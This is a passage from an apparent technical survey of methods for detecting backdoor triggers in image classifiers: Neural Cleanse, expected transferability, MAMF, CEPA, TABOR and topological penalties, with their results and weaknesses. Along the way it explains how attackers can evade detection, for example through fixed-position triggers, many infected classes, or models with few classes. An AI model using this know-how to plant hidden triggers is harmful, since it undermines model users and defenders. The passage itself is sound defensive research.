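We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the clean sizes follow a normal distribution and that all infected classes have equally small masks. If one infected class on its own would have an index of 3, the index falls to 2 when about 19% of the classes are infected. If it starts at 3.9, it falls to 2 at about 28%. The target in the YouTube Face model had an index of 3.9 on its own, and detection worked with up to 29% of the classes infected. For road signs, where the limit was 19%, Wang and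 colleagues report only that the index of a single infected class was above 3. The agreement is closer than we should expect from such a simple model, but it suggests that the limits differ because the test can tolerate more infected classes when their masks lie further below the clean ones, relative to the spread of the clean ones.

An attacker can plant many triggers in a model with few classes without hurting its performance much. Wang and colleagues found that the digit, road-sign and PubFig classifiers could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy. In the YouTube Face classifier, however, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes were infected.

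When the outlier test failed on the road-sign models with many infected classes, the search still recovered the right trigger for each infected class, and every infected class had a smaller mask than every clean class. The third premise, that the target stands out, failed, while the second still held. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered patches by eye. If every class is a target, there are no clean masks to compare against. *MM-BD* (2022), which detects backdoors with a different statistic, calls outlier detection "clearly an ill-posed problem" in this case.

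Several triggers for the same class do not cause this difficulty, because the search needs to find only one. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions on road signs, all with the same target class. A single run found one of the nine, and three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

### When a model has few classes

An outlier test estimates the normal range of mask sizes from the clean classes, so it has little data when a model has few classes. With two classes, both mask sizes are equally far from their median, and that distance is also the MAD. Both classes then have an index of 1/1.4826 = 0.67, whether their mask sizes are 60 and 61 or 5 and 500.

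With three classes, the result depends on how close two of the mask sizes are. If the sizes are 15, 60 and 80, the smallest mask has an index of 1.5, so the test misses that class even though its mask is a quarter the size of the next smallest. With sizes of 50, 60 and 63, the index is 2.2, and the test flags a class that barely differs from the others.

A threshold based on the mean and standard deviation can fail when there are few classes. *CLIP-Inspector* scores each class by how often its recovered trigger works and how low the loss becomes, and raises an alarm if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the mean. Among K values, none can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so this rule can never raise an alarm with four classes or fewer. With five, it can do so only if the other four scores are identical. *CLIP-Inspector* suggests choosing the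 threshold from a small set of models known to be clean or backdoored, if the defender has one. *CSO-LLM* switches to a fixed threshold on its own statistic when the number of classes is below a set minimum.

Searching separately for each pair of source and target classes gives more patch sizes to compare, 90 instead of ten for a ten-class model. For a two-class model, it still gives only two. Two-class models are common, for example in medicine, where a classifier may only have to decide whether a disease is present.

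### Testing whether a patch transfers between images

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, propose a test that judges each class on its own. They rule out a fixed limit on mask size because masks for images of 96 × 96 pixels were generally larger than those for images of 32 × 32, even though mask size separated target classes from clean ones fairly well within one set of images. The detector in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) instead fixes the patch size and applies an absolute threshold to the share of images converted.

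The new test starts from single images. In a clean classifier, the smallest patch that changes the label of one image usually exploits something particular to that image, and it rarely works on another. In a backdoored classifier, the search is likely to find something like the trigger, which works on most images. For a model with two classes, the defender tests whether one class is a target using clean images of the other:

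1. Take one clean image and search for the smallest patch that changes its label.
2. Put this patch on the remaining clean images of the same class, and record which of them change label.
3. Repeat the search from new random starting points, adding any newly converted images to the record, until four further searches add none.
4. Calculate the share of the remaining images that are on the record.
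5. Do this for every image and average the shares.

The average estimates the expected transferability, or ET. If it is above ½, the defender concludes that the other class is a target. Suppose the patches found for five images convert 4, 4, 3, 4 and 2 of the remaining four images. The shares are 1, 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.5, so the estimated ET is 0.85. This is above ½, so the defender raises an alarm.

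### Why the threshold is one half

Formally, ET is the probability that a patch found for a random image X also works on another random image Y of the same class. The definition counts every patch that works on X and is larger than the smallest possible one by no more than a margin ε, because a practical search rarely finds the exact minimum. Let P(both) be the probability that X and Y each have a patch that works on the other image, and P(neither) the probability that no such patch exists in either direction. Since X and Y are interchangeable, transfer from X to Y is as likely as transfer from Y to X. Adding the two probabilities counts the pairs with transfer in both directions twice, so

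2 × ET = 1 − P(neither) + P(both), or ET = ½ + ½ × (P(both) − P(neither)).

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer. In a clean classifier, a patch for an image that is hard to convert may also work on an easier one, but the reverse is less likely. If every pair had transfer in one direction only, ET would be exactly ½, and pairs without transfer lower it. For a simplified two-class problem with faint disturbances of the whole image, Xiang and colleagues prove that ET cannot exceed ½ without a backdoor.

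For real networks, the paper supports the threshold with measurements and a limiting argument. The measurements used four clean classifiers and ten pairs of images for each. For every pair, the paper searched for a patch that worked on each image separately and one that worked on both. For most pairs, the shared patch had to be larger than either separate one. The paper also proves that P(both) approaches zero as ε does, because two images then share a patch only if their smallest patches are almost exactly the same size. This proof assumes that sizes vary continuously, but the paper defines patches by masks of zeros and ones, whose sizes are whole numbers. Exact ties are therefore possible, which makes the proof weaker for patches than for faint disturbances.

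When there is a backdoor, the planted trigger works on both images. Xiang and colleagues prove that ET is then exactly 1 if the trigger works on every image and is no larger than ε. But the argument for clean classes needs a small ε, and with a small ε this guarantee covers only small triggers. The theory explains why ½ is a natural threshold, but only experiments can show whether ET exceeds it for a trigger of realistic size.

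### Results of the transferability test

Xiang and colleagues built two-class tasks from six image datasets, trained clean and backdoored classifiers on them, and used 20 clean images per class for detection. In most of the backdoored models, both classes were targets, each with its own trigger. A detection counted only if the test identified every target class. The table gives the results for patch attacks when the test used the search from Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues ran no patch attacks on the two greyscale datasets.

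| Images | Patch backdoors detected | Clean classifiers passed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| STL-10 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | 18 of 20 |
| MNIST | – | 19 of 20 |

With the same threshold throughout, the test detected 103 of 105 patch backdoors and raised false alarms on 14 of 145 clean classifiers. For backdoors triggered by faint disturbances, it used a different search and detected 136 of 145 with no false alarms. Xiang and colleagues attribute the missed backdoors mainly to searches that failed to recover the trigger's important features. They suspect that false alarms arise when a class has a distinctive feature that fits in a small patch, so a patch found for one image also works on others. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example, a recovered CIFAR-10 trigger that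 resembles an aeroplane and makes the model classify images as "airplane".

For models with more than two classes, the defender treats all classes except the candidate target as a single class. Xiang and colleagues compared this version with two outlier tests on ten five-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, using faint disturbances and three clean images per class. The first was their own earlier test, which assumes a single target. The second applied the MAD, with a threshold of 2, to the sizes of the same disturbances.

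| Test | One target | Two targets | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected transferability | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier outlier test | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| MAD test | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The samples are small, but the difference with two targets is too large to be due to chance. Two infected classes out of five distort the median, which ET does not use. *UMD* (2023) extends the idea to attacks with arbitrary combinations of source and target classes by measuring whether the trigger recovered for one pair of classes also works on another.

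The experiments do not test whether ET can detect large triggers. The planted patches covered about 1% of the image or less, and the multi-class tests used no patches. Large triggers may well be a problem for ET too, because a patch much smaller than the trigger can often convert a single image. The search would then return a patch that works on that image alone, and ET would stay low.

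## Fixing the patch size and counting misclassified images

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that converts nearly all images. In Xiang and colleagues' 2020 paper, the defender instead fixes a small square in advance and searches for the pattern on it that makes the classifier mislabel as many images as possible. The defender then measures the share that end up in the target class, called the maximum achievable misclassification fraction (MAMF). The MAMF should be high even on a very small square if there is a planted trigger, and should stay low for clean classes.

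The square does not move during the search, so the method works only if the network responds to the trigger, or to enough of it, at the place where the defender put the square.

### The search and the score

The defender treats every ordered pair of classes separately, one as the source class s and the other as the target class t, so a backdoor with a single source class can still show up. Let D be the clean images of class s that the classifier labels correctly, and let the mask M be 1 inside a square of w × w pixels and 0 elsewhere. The search looks for the pattern v that maximises

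Σ pₜ((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ v), summed over the images x in D,

where pₜ is the probability that the classifier gives to class t. With the best pattern in place, the defender counts the converted images:

ρ(s, t, w) = number of images in D now assigned to t / number of images in D.

This is the MAMF for one pair and one width. The defender repeats the search for L different widths and takes the average,

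ρ̄(s, t) = (1/L) × Σ ρ(s, t, w), summed over the widths w.

If the largest of these averages, ρ*, exceeds a threshold π, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor and identifies the corresponding pair as its source and target classes.

The widths are the whole numbers between 0.08 and 0.22 times the width of the image. For a 32 × 32 image these limits are 2.56 and 7.04, so the defender tries squares 3 to 7 pixels wide, which cover between 0.9% and 4.8% of the image. Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so trying all five widths for each pair takes 450 searches. The number of searches grows with the square of the number of classes. For larger images Xiang and colleagues skipped some widths, trying nine for images 128 pixels wide and seven for images 256 pixels wide.

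Some invented values show how the average works.

| Width | Pixels covered | MAMF, pair with a trigger | MAMF, clean pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.24 |

A threshold of 0.7 separates the two pairs. The average is higher for pairs that convert images even at the smallest widths. If no pattern works on fewer than 25 pixels, the two smallest squares contribute nothing, and the average cannot exceed 3/5 = 0.6 even if the larger squares convert every image. For images of this size, the test can therefore detect a backdoor only if the pattern has some effect on 16 pixels or fewer.

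Xiang and colleagues set the upper limit on the width so that the square stays smaller than the objects in the images. On a larger square, the search could draw a small picture of the target class, which would make even a clean model assign images to that class. The lower limit must leave room for some recognisable part of a trigger. They suggest that a defender could choose the upper limit separately for each dataset, for example as the width at which half of the class pairs reach a MAMF of 0.4. They did not try this, and used an upper limit of 0.22 throughout.

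Fixing the mask removes λ and leaves fewer values to find. For a CIFAR-10 image, Neural Cleanse adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values, while a 7 × 7 square has only 147 colour values. The mask is 1 across the whole square, so the search also avoids the problem Tao and colleagues described, where a mask value of 0 hides the effect of a pixel's colour.

The objective adds up probabilities, whereas Neural Cleanse uses their logarithms, and this changes which images matter most. As the network's raw score for class t (the number that softmax turns into a probability) rises, an image with probability p increases the sum of probabilities at a rate of p(1 − p) and reduces the cross-entropy loss at a rate of 1 − p. At p = 0.001, these rates are about 0.001 and 0.999. Cross-entropy therefore gives most weight to the images least likely to be classified as t, while the sum of probabilities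 gives most weight to those close to changing label. The sum suits a defender who wants to count the images that change label, but its gradient is very small if every image starts with a probability near zero, which gives the search little guidance.

### Triggers that work anywhere in the image

The square can go anywhere because a trigger trained in varied positions should work in any position, a property that Xiang and colleagues call spatial invariance.

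To test this, they planted nine triggers, each in a different classifier. For each trigger, they generated many candidate images with the object in a random place and kept those in which it looked plausible. A rainbow, for example, had to be in the sky. At test time, they placed eight of the triggers at random, whether or not the result looked plausible, and fitted the ninth, a pair of sunglasses, to each face by hand. The eight randomly placed triggers still converted between 84.0% and 99.3% of the source images. The rainbow converted 96.4%, although it must often have appeared where no rainbow had been in the training images.

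The attacker's trigger works anywhere in the image, which suggests, but does not prove, that the defender's search does too. More direct evidence comes from a single classifier, backdoored so that adding a butterfly makes it label deer as horses. Xiang and colleagues had placed the search square in the top left corner, and they repeated the search in the other three. Each time, the backdoored classifier scored far above its clean counterpart. They did not report a search in the middle of the image, where the square would also hide part of the animal and might raise the scores of clean pairs.

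*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) provides independent evidence that varied training images produce this invariance. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a trigger, a 3 × 3 black and grey square in the bottom right corner. Flipping the test images from left to right reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to about 1%. They then trained new classifiers on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped, shrunk by up to four pixels and padded back to full size. The trigger now worked on 100% of the images, whether or not they were flipped or shrunk. When the researchers printed a few images and photographed them from different distances, only the trigger trained with these variations worked on all the photographs.

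### Noisy and cropped triggers

A small square can hold only part of a large trigger, and the search will not reproduce that part exactly. The method therefore also requires that a changed or incomplete trigger still cause the classifier to misclassify many images, a property Xiang and colleagues call robustness.

They tested this in two ways. They added random noise to every pixel of the trigger, or they cut the trigger down to its central part, keeping 64% or 36% of its size. The table gives the percentage of source images converted. It lists noise by its standard deviation, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. (The paper gives two different sets of variances, but one set is the square of the other, so the larger values are most likely standard deviations.)

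| Trigger | Unchanged | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Central 64% | Central 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 99.3 | 85.2 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| Butterfly | 98.0 | 97.8 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 67.8 | 26.3 |
| Rainbow | 96.4 | 62.4 | 46.9 | 23.6 | 96.0 | 29.1 |
| Bug and butterfly | 98.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 81.7 | 60.2 |
| Gas tank | 97.9 | 78.4 | 45.6 | 32.0 | 91.4 | 46.0 |
| Marmot | 92.0 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
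| Tennis ball | 84.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 |
| Bullet holes | 91.4 | 91.3 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 20.7 |
| Sunglasses | 93.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |

The strongest noise turns a mid-grey value black or white about 62% of the time, yet six of the nine triggers still converted more than half of the images. The rainbow, the gas tank and the tennis ball each converted less than a third. Cropping did more damage. With 36% of the trigger left, only four triggers converted more than half of the images, and the average over all nine was 46%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that most altered triggers keep a high success rate, which is fair for mild changes but generous for the heaviest cropping.

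The weak results after cropping are little evidence against the detector. Cropping keeps the centre of the trigger, whether or not the network relies on it, and removes the frames of a pair of sunglasses and most of a set of scattered bullet holes. The defender's search can choose any pattern, so if it works well, it should do at least as well as the cropped trigger on a square of the same size in the same place. A good result after cropping therefore suggests that the search can succeed.

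Robustness also depends on the kind of change made to the image. Xiang and colleagues tried blurring images to detect triggers while a classifier is in use. Replacing each pixel by the average of a 2 × 2 block changed the label of 87.4% of the images with a butterfly, compared with 20.3% of clean images. Noise had hardly affected the same butterfly, possibly because the network relies on fine detail that blurring removes. Blurring changed the label of only 23.0% of the images with the marmot.

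Li and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they changed the brightness of their grey and black square. Making the grey pixels darker sharply reduced the success rate, but making them lighter had little effect. A defender's search could therefore work without matching the original shade, as long as its grey pixels are too light rather than too dark.

### Nine attacks, and the comparison with Neural Cleanse

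The main experiment covers the same nine triggers across five image datasets and five network designs. Every attack has one source class and one target class. For each backdoored classifier, Xiang and colleagues also trained a clean one with the same settings.

| Images | Trigger | Source → target | Clean images per class for MAMF | Neural Cleanse raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bug | Cat → dog | 200 | No |
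| CIFAR-10 | Butterfly | Deer → horse | 200 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Rainbow | Airplane → bird | 200 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Bug and butterfly | Frog → bird | 200 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Gas tank | Truck → automobile | 200 | No |
| CIFAR-100 | Marmot | Road → bed | 50 | No |
| Pet breeds | Tennis ball | Chihuahua → Abyssinian | 30 | Yes |
| House numbers | Bullet holes | 3 → 8 | 200 | No |
| Public figures' faces | Sunglasses | Barack Obama → Cristiano Ronaldo | 9 | No |

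Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all nine backdoored classifiers from all nine clean ones. In every backdoored classifier, the attacker's chosen pair had the highest average, even in the CIFAR-100 classifier, which had 9,900 pairs.

These scores are strong evidence that compact patterns can set off a backdoor. For the seven attacks on 32 × 32 images, an average of at least 0.8 over five widths means the five values sum to at least 4. The three largest squares can contribute at most 3, so the two smallest, of 9 and 16 pixels, must contribute at least 1. These two therefore converted at least half of the source images on average. This holds even for the bullet holes, whose cropped centre worked on only 20.7% of images.

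The comparison with Neural Cleanse is less informative because Neural Cleanse assumes that every class is a source class, which is not true of any of these attacks. Xiang and colleagues tuned λ in its favour, but in seven of the nine attacks they gave it fewer clean images than the MAMF search (100 per class instead of 200, or 10 instead of 50).

The MAMF detector also differs from Neural Cleanse in three ways at once: it searches each pair of classes separately, fixes the mask, and replaces the outlier test with an absolute threshold. Running Neural Cleanse's search on each pair would have shown how much of the advantage comes from searching pairs separately. Nine detections against two show that a defender should not assume every class is a source class, but not that a fixed square is better than a free mask.

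Xiang and colleagues also trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the bug, the butterfly or the rainbow converted images of all nine other classes. They used 20 poisoned images from each source class. The triggers converted between 95.3% and 98.7% of test images, and the MAMF scores were again well above those of the clean classifiers. These attacks meet Neural Cleanse's assumption about source classes, so testing Neural Cleanse on them would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper gives no such results.

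### Why a small clean set raises false alarms

The detector needs enough clean images to distinguish a pattern that works on a whole class from one that happens to work on a few pictures. Xiang and colleagues repeated the search for the bug trigger with 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 images per class. With more than ten, the backdoored and clean classifiers were clearly separated. With fewer, the clean classifier's MAMF climbed towards 1 as the square grew. The same happened with the clean face recogniser, which they tested with nine images per class, although the backdoored one still scored much higher.

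If the search always finds the best pattern, the expected MAMF can only stay the same or fall as the clean set grows. With one image, the MAMF is 1 if any pattern converts that image. With two, a single pattern has to convert both for the MAMF to be 1, which is at least as hard. More generally, leaving out each of n images in turn gives n smaller sets. The best pattern for all n images has a success rate equal to its average success rate over these sets, and on each set some other pattern may do better. For a pair with a planted trigger, the MAMF stays high because one pattern works on nearly all images.

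Xiang and colleagues advise a defender with few images to use a smaller threshold. This looks like a slip, because a clean classifier could score too high, and a smaller threshold would make that false alarm more likely. A higher threshold or smaller squares would compensate.

Another remedy would be to search on some of the clean images and count conversions on the rest. The MAMF formula uses the same images for both, so a pattern can score higher by exploiting the peculiarities of those images. The transferability test that the same group published two years later avoids this by counting only images that the search did not use. With nine images per class, though, splitting the set would leave very few for either the search or the count.

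### How much the threshold range proves

The range from 0.6 to 0.8 describes the experiment's results. Xiang and colleagues did not fix a threshold beforehand and test it on new classifiers, so the range does not independently estimate how often the detector errs.

Even if they had chosen 0.7 in advance, nine clean classifiers would be too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A detector that raises false alarms on 28% of clean classifiers would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on nine. The same limit applies to missed backdoors. Four of the nine clean classifiers are also the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10, which makes the sample less varied.

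The number of classes may also affect the score ρ*, which is the highest average among 30 pairs for the pet classifier and among 9,900 for the CIFAR-100 classifier. The highest of many values tends to be larger than the highest of a few. The researchers also warn that two very similar classes can give a high score without a backdoor. A fixed threshold does not account for either effect.

Xiang and colleagues' 2022 objection to a fixed limit on mask size also applies to the MAMF. A suitable threshold may depend on the images and the attack, and the defender has no clean classifiers trained for the same task from which to set it.

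### Triggers that stay in one corner

Spatial invariance depends on how the attacker trained the trigger. To show this, Xiang and colleagues repeated the butterfly attack but changed only the butterfly's position, putting it in the bottom left corner of every poisoned image. Accuracy on clean images was 87.2%, about the same as before. They then added the butterfly to four groups of 1,000 deer images.

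| Position of the butterfly at test time | Labelled "horse" |
|---|---|
| Bottom left corner, as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

A butterfly patch trained at varied positions converted 98.0% of images when placed at random. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in their 3 × 3 square: its success rate fell from 100% to below 50% when they moved it two or three pixels. The tolerance for movement differs, but in both experiments the network had learned the pattern at a particular position.

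This probably defeats the MAMF detector if the search square is in a different place from the trigger. The defender searches in the top left corner, but the network has learned to look for a butterfly in the bottom left. The search may find no shortcut in the top left, so the pair of classes would score like a clean one. The search can try patterns other than the butterfly, and one of them might still exploit the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues do not report running their detector on this classifier, so the failure is likely but unconfirmed.

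Fixed triggers are common. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on squares that stayed in one place. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of trigger characteristics, lists the settings of published attacks and gives the patch position for six of them. Five of these use only corners, the centre, or the middle of the top or bottom edge, and the sixth uses random positions in one setting and a corner in another. BackdoorBench, a benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues, implements the BadNets attack as a small patch with a fixed pattern in a fixed location. The nine attacks on which the MAMF detector succeeded therefore differ from those most of the field uses for testing.

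Xiang and colleagues give three reasons for setting fixed triggers aside:

- an object that always appears in the same spot will look out of place in many images;
- someone who checks the training data could notice that the pixels in that spot have an unusual distribution;
- the trigger stops working when it moves slightly.

The first two reasons apply only if someone inspects the training data, but in the scenario of Gu and colleagues, nobody outside the dishonest firm sees a poisoned image. The third reason applies to an attacker who sticks an object on a road sign, but not to one who submits image files, because software can put a patch in exactly the same place every time. A defender who receives a finished model cannot tell which kind of attacker to expect.

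Ordinary training may blur the distinction, because many trainers randomly crop, flip or rotate their images to help the network generalise. If they do this after the attacker has added the trigger, the trigger moves too. The trained classifier might therefore tolerate some movement of a fixed trigger, although random crops usually shift an image by only a few pixels, which would not carry a trigger from one corner to another. Xiang and colleagues used such changes for three of their five datasets, but not for CIFAR-10, on which they ran the placement experiment.

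A defender could also repeat the search with the square in different places. Any 3 × 3 trigger in a 32 × 32 image lies completely inside at least one of 36 squares of 7 × 7 pixels, arranged in a grid with steps of five pixels. Searching all 36 would take 36 times as much computation at that width. It would also raise the scores of clean classifiers, both because the defender takes the highest of many results and because some squares cover part of the object in the picture, so the range of 0.6 to 0.8 would no longer apply. Neural Cleanse is better suited to this case because its mask can take any position in the image.

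### Later detectors and fixed triggers

The group's later experiments do include patches in a fixed place, but with other detectors. In their 2022 paper, Xiang and colleagues chose a random location for each patch and kept it for the whole attack. The transferability test, using Neural Cleanse's search with its free mask, detected nearly all of these backdoors. This suggests that fixed placement is not a serious problem for a search that covers the whole image, at least for small patches in classifiers with two classes.

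Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from the same group, go further and drop the mask altogether. One of their attacks on CIFAR-10 puts a random 3 × 3 patch in a randomly chosen spot, the same for all images in that attack. Their detector, CEPA, gives every clean image x its own small change δₓ, which may fall on any pixels. The changes only have to produce a similar effect inside the network. With f(x) for the outputs of an internal layer and μ for a shift that all images should share, the search minimises the average over the images of

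−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖².

The first term pushes each image towards class t. The second penalises images whose internal outputs shift differently from the rest. The search starts with no change and stops when enough images, for example 90%, have changed label, which keeps the changes small. The defender then divides the remaining spread of the shifts around μ by the length of μ. A planted trigger should give an unusually low ratio, because it moves all images strongly in the same direction inside the network. In a clean class, images should reach the target in different ways, so their shifts should have little in common.

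The defender no longer has to guess where the patch is. Li and colleagues report a distinctive signal for several types of trigger, including faint patterns and warped images, which a square patch could not imitate. However, the search produces a direction inside the network and a different change for each image, so the defender has no single mask and pattern to inspect.

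## Assumptions about the patch's shape, and triggers that break them

A search that penalises the size of the mask assumes that the trigger is small. Neural Cleanse assumes little else about the trigger's shape, and it often returns specks scattered across the image or one large blotch. Later methods add assumptions about what a planted patch looks like, to steer the search away from such results. These assumptions help only if they fit some patch that sets off the backdoor, and a trigger that changes the whole image may not fit any description of a patch.

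### TABOR's four penalties

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) began *TABOR* by studying Neural Cleanse's mistakes. They ran its search on a clean road-sign classifier and a backdoored one. Many of the patches the search returned were scattered or very large, and some were compact but covered the sign itself. Even when it found the planted trigger, it could add surrounding pixels that had no effect.

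To rule out such patches, the researchers had to decide what a real trigger looks like. They considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image. They argued that a trigger in the middle could hide something important, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, and so change how people read the image too.

TABOR adds four penalties to the classification loss. In the table, v′ = (1 − m) ⊙ v is the part of the pattern outside the mask, y is an image's true class, and t is the candidate target.

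| Penalty | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | λ₁E(m) + λ₂E(v′) | Large patches |
| R₂ | λ₃s(m) + λ₄s(v′) | Scattered patches |
| R₃ | λ₅ · ℓ(y, f((1 − m) ⊙ x)) | Patches that hide the object |
| R₄ | λ₆ · ℓ(t, f(m ⊙ v)) | Patches that do not work alone |

In R₁, E is the sum of the L1 and L2 norms. Applying it to m keeps the patch small. The pattern has no effect on the image where the mask is 0, and the penalty on v′ removes any colours left there.

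The term s in R₂ sums the squared differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below. A solid 4 × 4 square in the middle of the image scores 16, one for each unit of its border, whereas 16 separate pixels score 64. The penalty therefore favours solid shapes.

R₃ measures how badly the classifier recognises the original object when the masked area is blacked out. R₃ is low when the patch sits in an empty corner and high when it covers the object.

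R₄ places the patch on a black background and measures how far the classifier is from labelling it t. Guo and colleagues took this idea from methods for explaining a classifier's decisions, which look for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same label. R₄ keeps the patch effective without an image behind it while the size penalty removes idle pixels. It assumes that the trigger works with no object in the picture, which may not hold for a partial backdoor.

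All six weights start small. TABOR multiplies them by a common factor when the patch converts enough images and divides them by that factor otherwise, so their ratios stay as the defender set them.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the mask size in the outlier test with a score for each class,

log(area) + log(border) − log(p₁) − log(p₂) − log(p₃).

Area and border are the patch's area and its value of s, scaled to the size of the image. The other three quantities are shares of images:

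- p₁ is the share that the classifier mislabels when they carry the patch;
- p₂ is the share that it recognises when the patch's area is black;
- p₃ is the share that it classifies as expected from the most important part of the patched image alone.

A low score indicates a planted trigger. Halving any of the three shares raises the score by log 2, as much as doubling the area does.

### Results on triggers in the corners

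The main experiment used 40 backdoored classifiers, half for German road signs and half for 50 ImageNet classes. Each trigger was a square or the Firefox logo, placed in a corner at one of five sizes. Guo and colleagues report that TABOR correctly judged in every case whether a backdoor was present, though it often flagged additional classes. Neural Cleanse missed many of the backdoors and wrongly flagged a clean classifier.

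They also measured how well each recovered mask overlapped the planted trigger. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the trigger, recall is the share of the trigger that the mask covers, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. A mask that lies wholly inside the trigger but covers only a quarter of it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.4. The table averages the scores over the ten classifiers of each type. (It counts a mask that misses the trigger completely as 0, and corrects one score that the paper prints ten times too high.)

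| Images and trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs, white square | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Road signs, Firefox logo | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, black square | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, Firefox logo | 0.09 | 0.21 |

TABOR's masks fit better in all four groups, and best for squares, the shape that most suits its smoothness penalty. But the comparison has several weaknesses. Guo and colleagues changed the search and the score together without testing the penalties one at a time, so the source of the improvement is unclear. Neural Cleanse also found the right target class in two further tests, one with deeper networks and one with the Trojan Attack on a face recogniser. In its original paper, Neural Cleanse had detected white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels, the largest size that Guo and colleagues tried, on the same road-sign images. Neural Cleanse needs careful tuning, which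 may explain part of the disagreement.

The experiment also included only one clean classifier for each set of images, too few to show how often TABOR raises false alarms. A later comparison, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* by Wang, Mei and colleagues, tested TABOR on 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and 20 with a patch backdoor. TABOR detected all 20 backdoors but flagged three of the clean classifiers.

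### Whether TABOR favours the edge of the image

Xiang and colleagues (2020) write that TABOR penalises patches away from the edge of the image. They object that real triggers, such as glasses on a face or a sticker on a stop sign, are often away from the edge.

They are right about the assumption, since Guo and colleagues restrict themselves to corners, but none of the four penalties measures distance from the edge. R₃ depends only on which pixels the classifier needs to recognise the object, so a patch in the middle adds nothing to R₃ if it covers pixels the classifier can do without. R₃ does push the patch outwards in a road-sign photograph, where the sign fills the centre.

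R₂ also gives slightly lower scores to patches at the image's edge, probably by accident. A 4 × 4 square scores 16 in the middle of the image, 12 against one side and 8 in a corner, because pixels at the edge have no neighbours beyond it to differ from.

The effect of R₃ also depends on its weight. The weights on mask size (λ₁) and on hiding the object (λ₅) are equal in the road-sign settings, but in the ImageNet settings λ₁ is 1,000 times as large as λ₅. If the loss is averaged over the images, as is usual, covering one more pixel would have to raise the loss by about 1,000 for R₃ to match the size penalty. R₃ can therefore hardly have influenced where the ImageNet patches ended up.

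### Keeping the mask in one piece

The smoothness penalty is high for long, thin shapes. A line of 16 pixels scores 34, about twice as much as a square of the same area. In *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021) instead penalised the number of separate pieces, to keep the patch together without restricting its shape or size.

A piece, or connected component, is a group of covered pixels that are all linked through neighbouring covered pixels. A square sticker has one component, and five bullet holes have five. The search cannot optimise the number of components directly, because most small changes to the mask leave it unchanged, and then it jumps. Hu and colleagues instead use persistent homology, a mathematical method that measures how distinct each piece is.

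The method treats the mask values as heights in a landscape under water. As the water level falls from 1 to 0, an island appears at each peak, and two islands merge when the level reaches the lowest point on the ridge between them. An island's birth is the level at which it appears, its death is the level at which it merges into one with a higher peak, and its persistence is the difference between the two levels.

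Take one row of mask values: 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.

| Peak | Birth | Death | Persistence | Persistence squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Never merges into a higher island | Largest | Not counted |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The topological loss is

Σ (birth − death)², summed over all islands except the most persistent.

Here this term is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and it reaches zero when only one island is left. Unlike a count of islands, it changes smoothly with the mask values. The search can reduce the 0.16 by lowering the peak of 0.7, which erases the island, or by raising the gap of 0.3, which builds a bridge to it. Both work at the same rate, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the outcome depends on the other terms. The classification loss helps preserve islands that help to change the label, while a separate penalty on mask size pushes the search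 towards erasing the rest.

### Several candidates from an open-ended search

Hu and colleagues also wanted to avoid a separate search for every class. Their search lowers the probability of the label the classifier originally gave the image, without specifying a new one. This saves time when there are many classes, but the classifier may then assign the image to the nearest class instead of the attacker's target.

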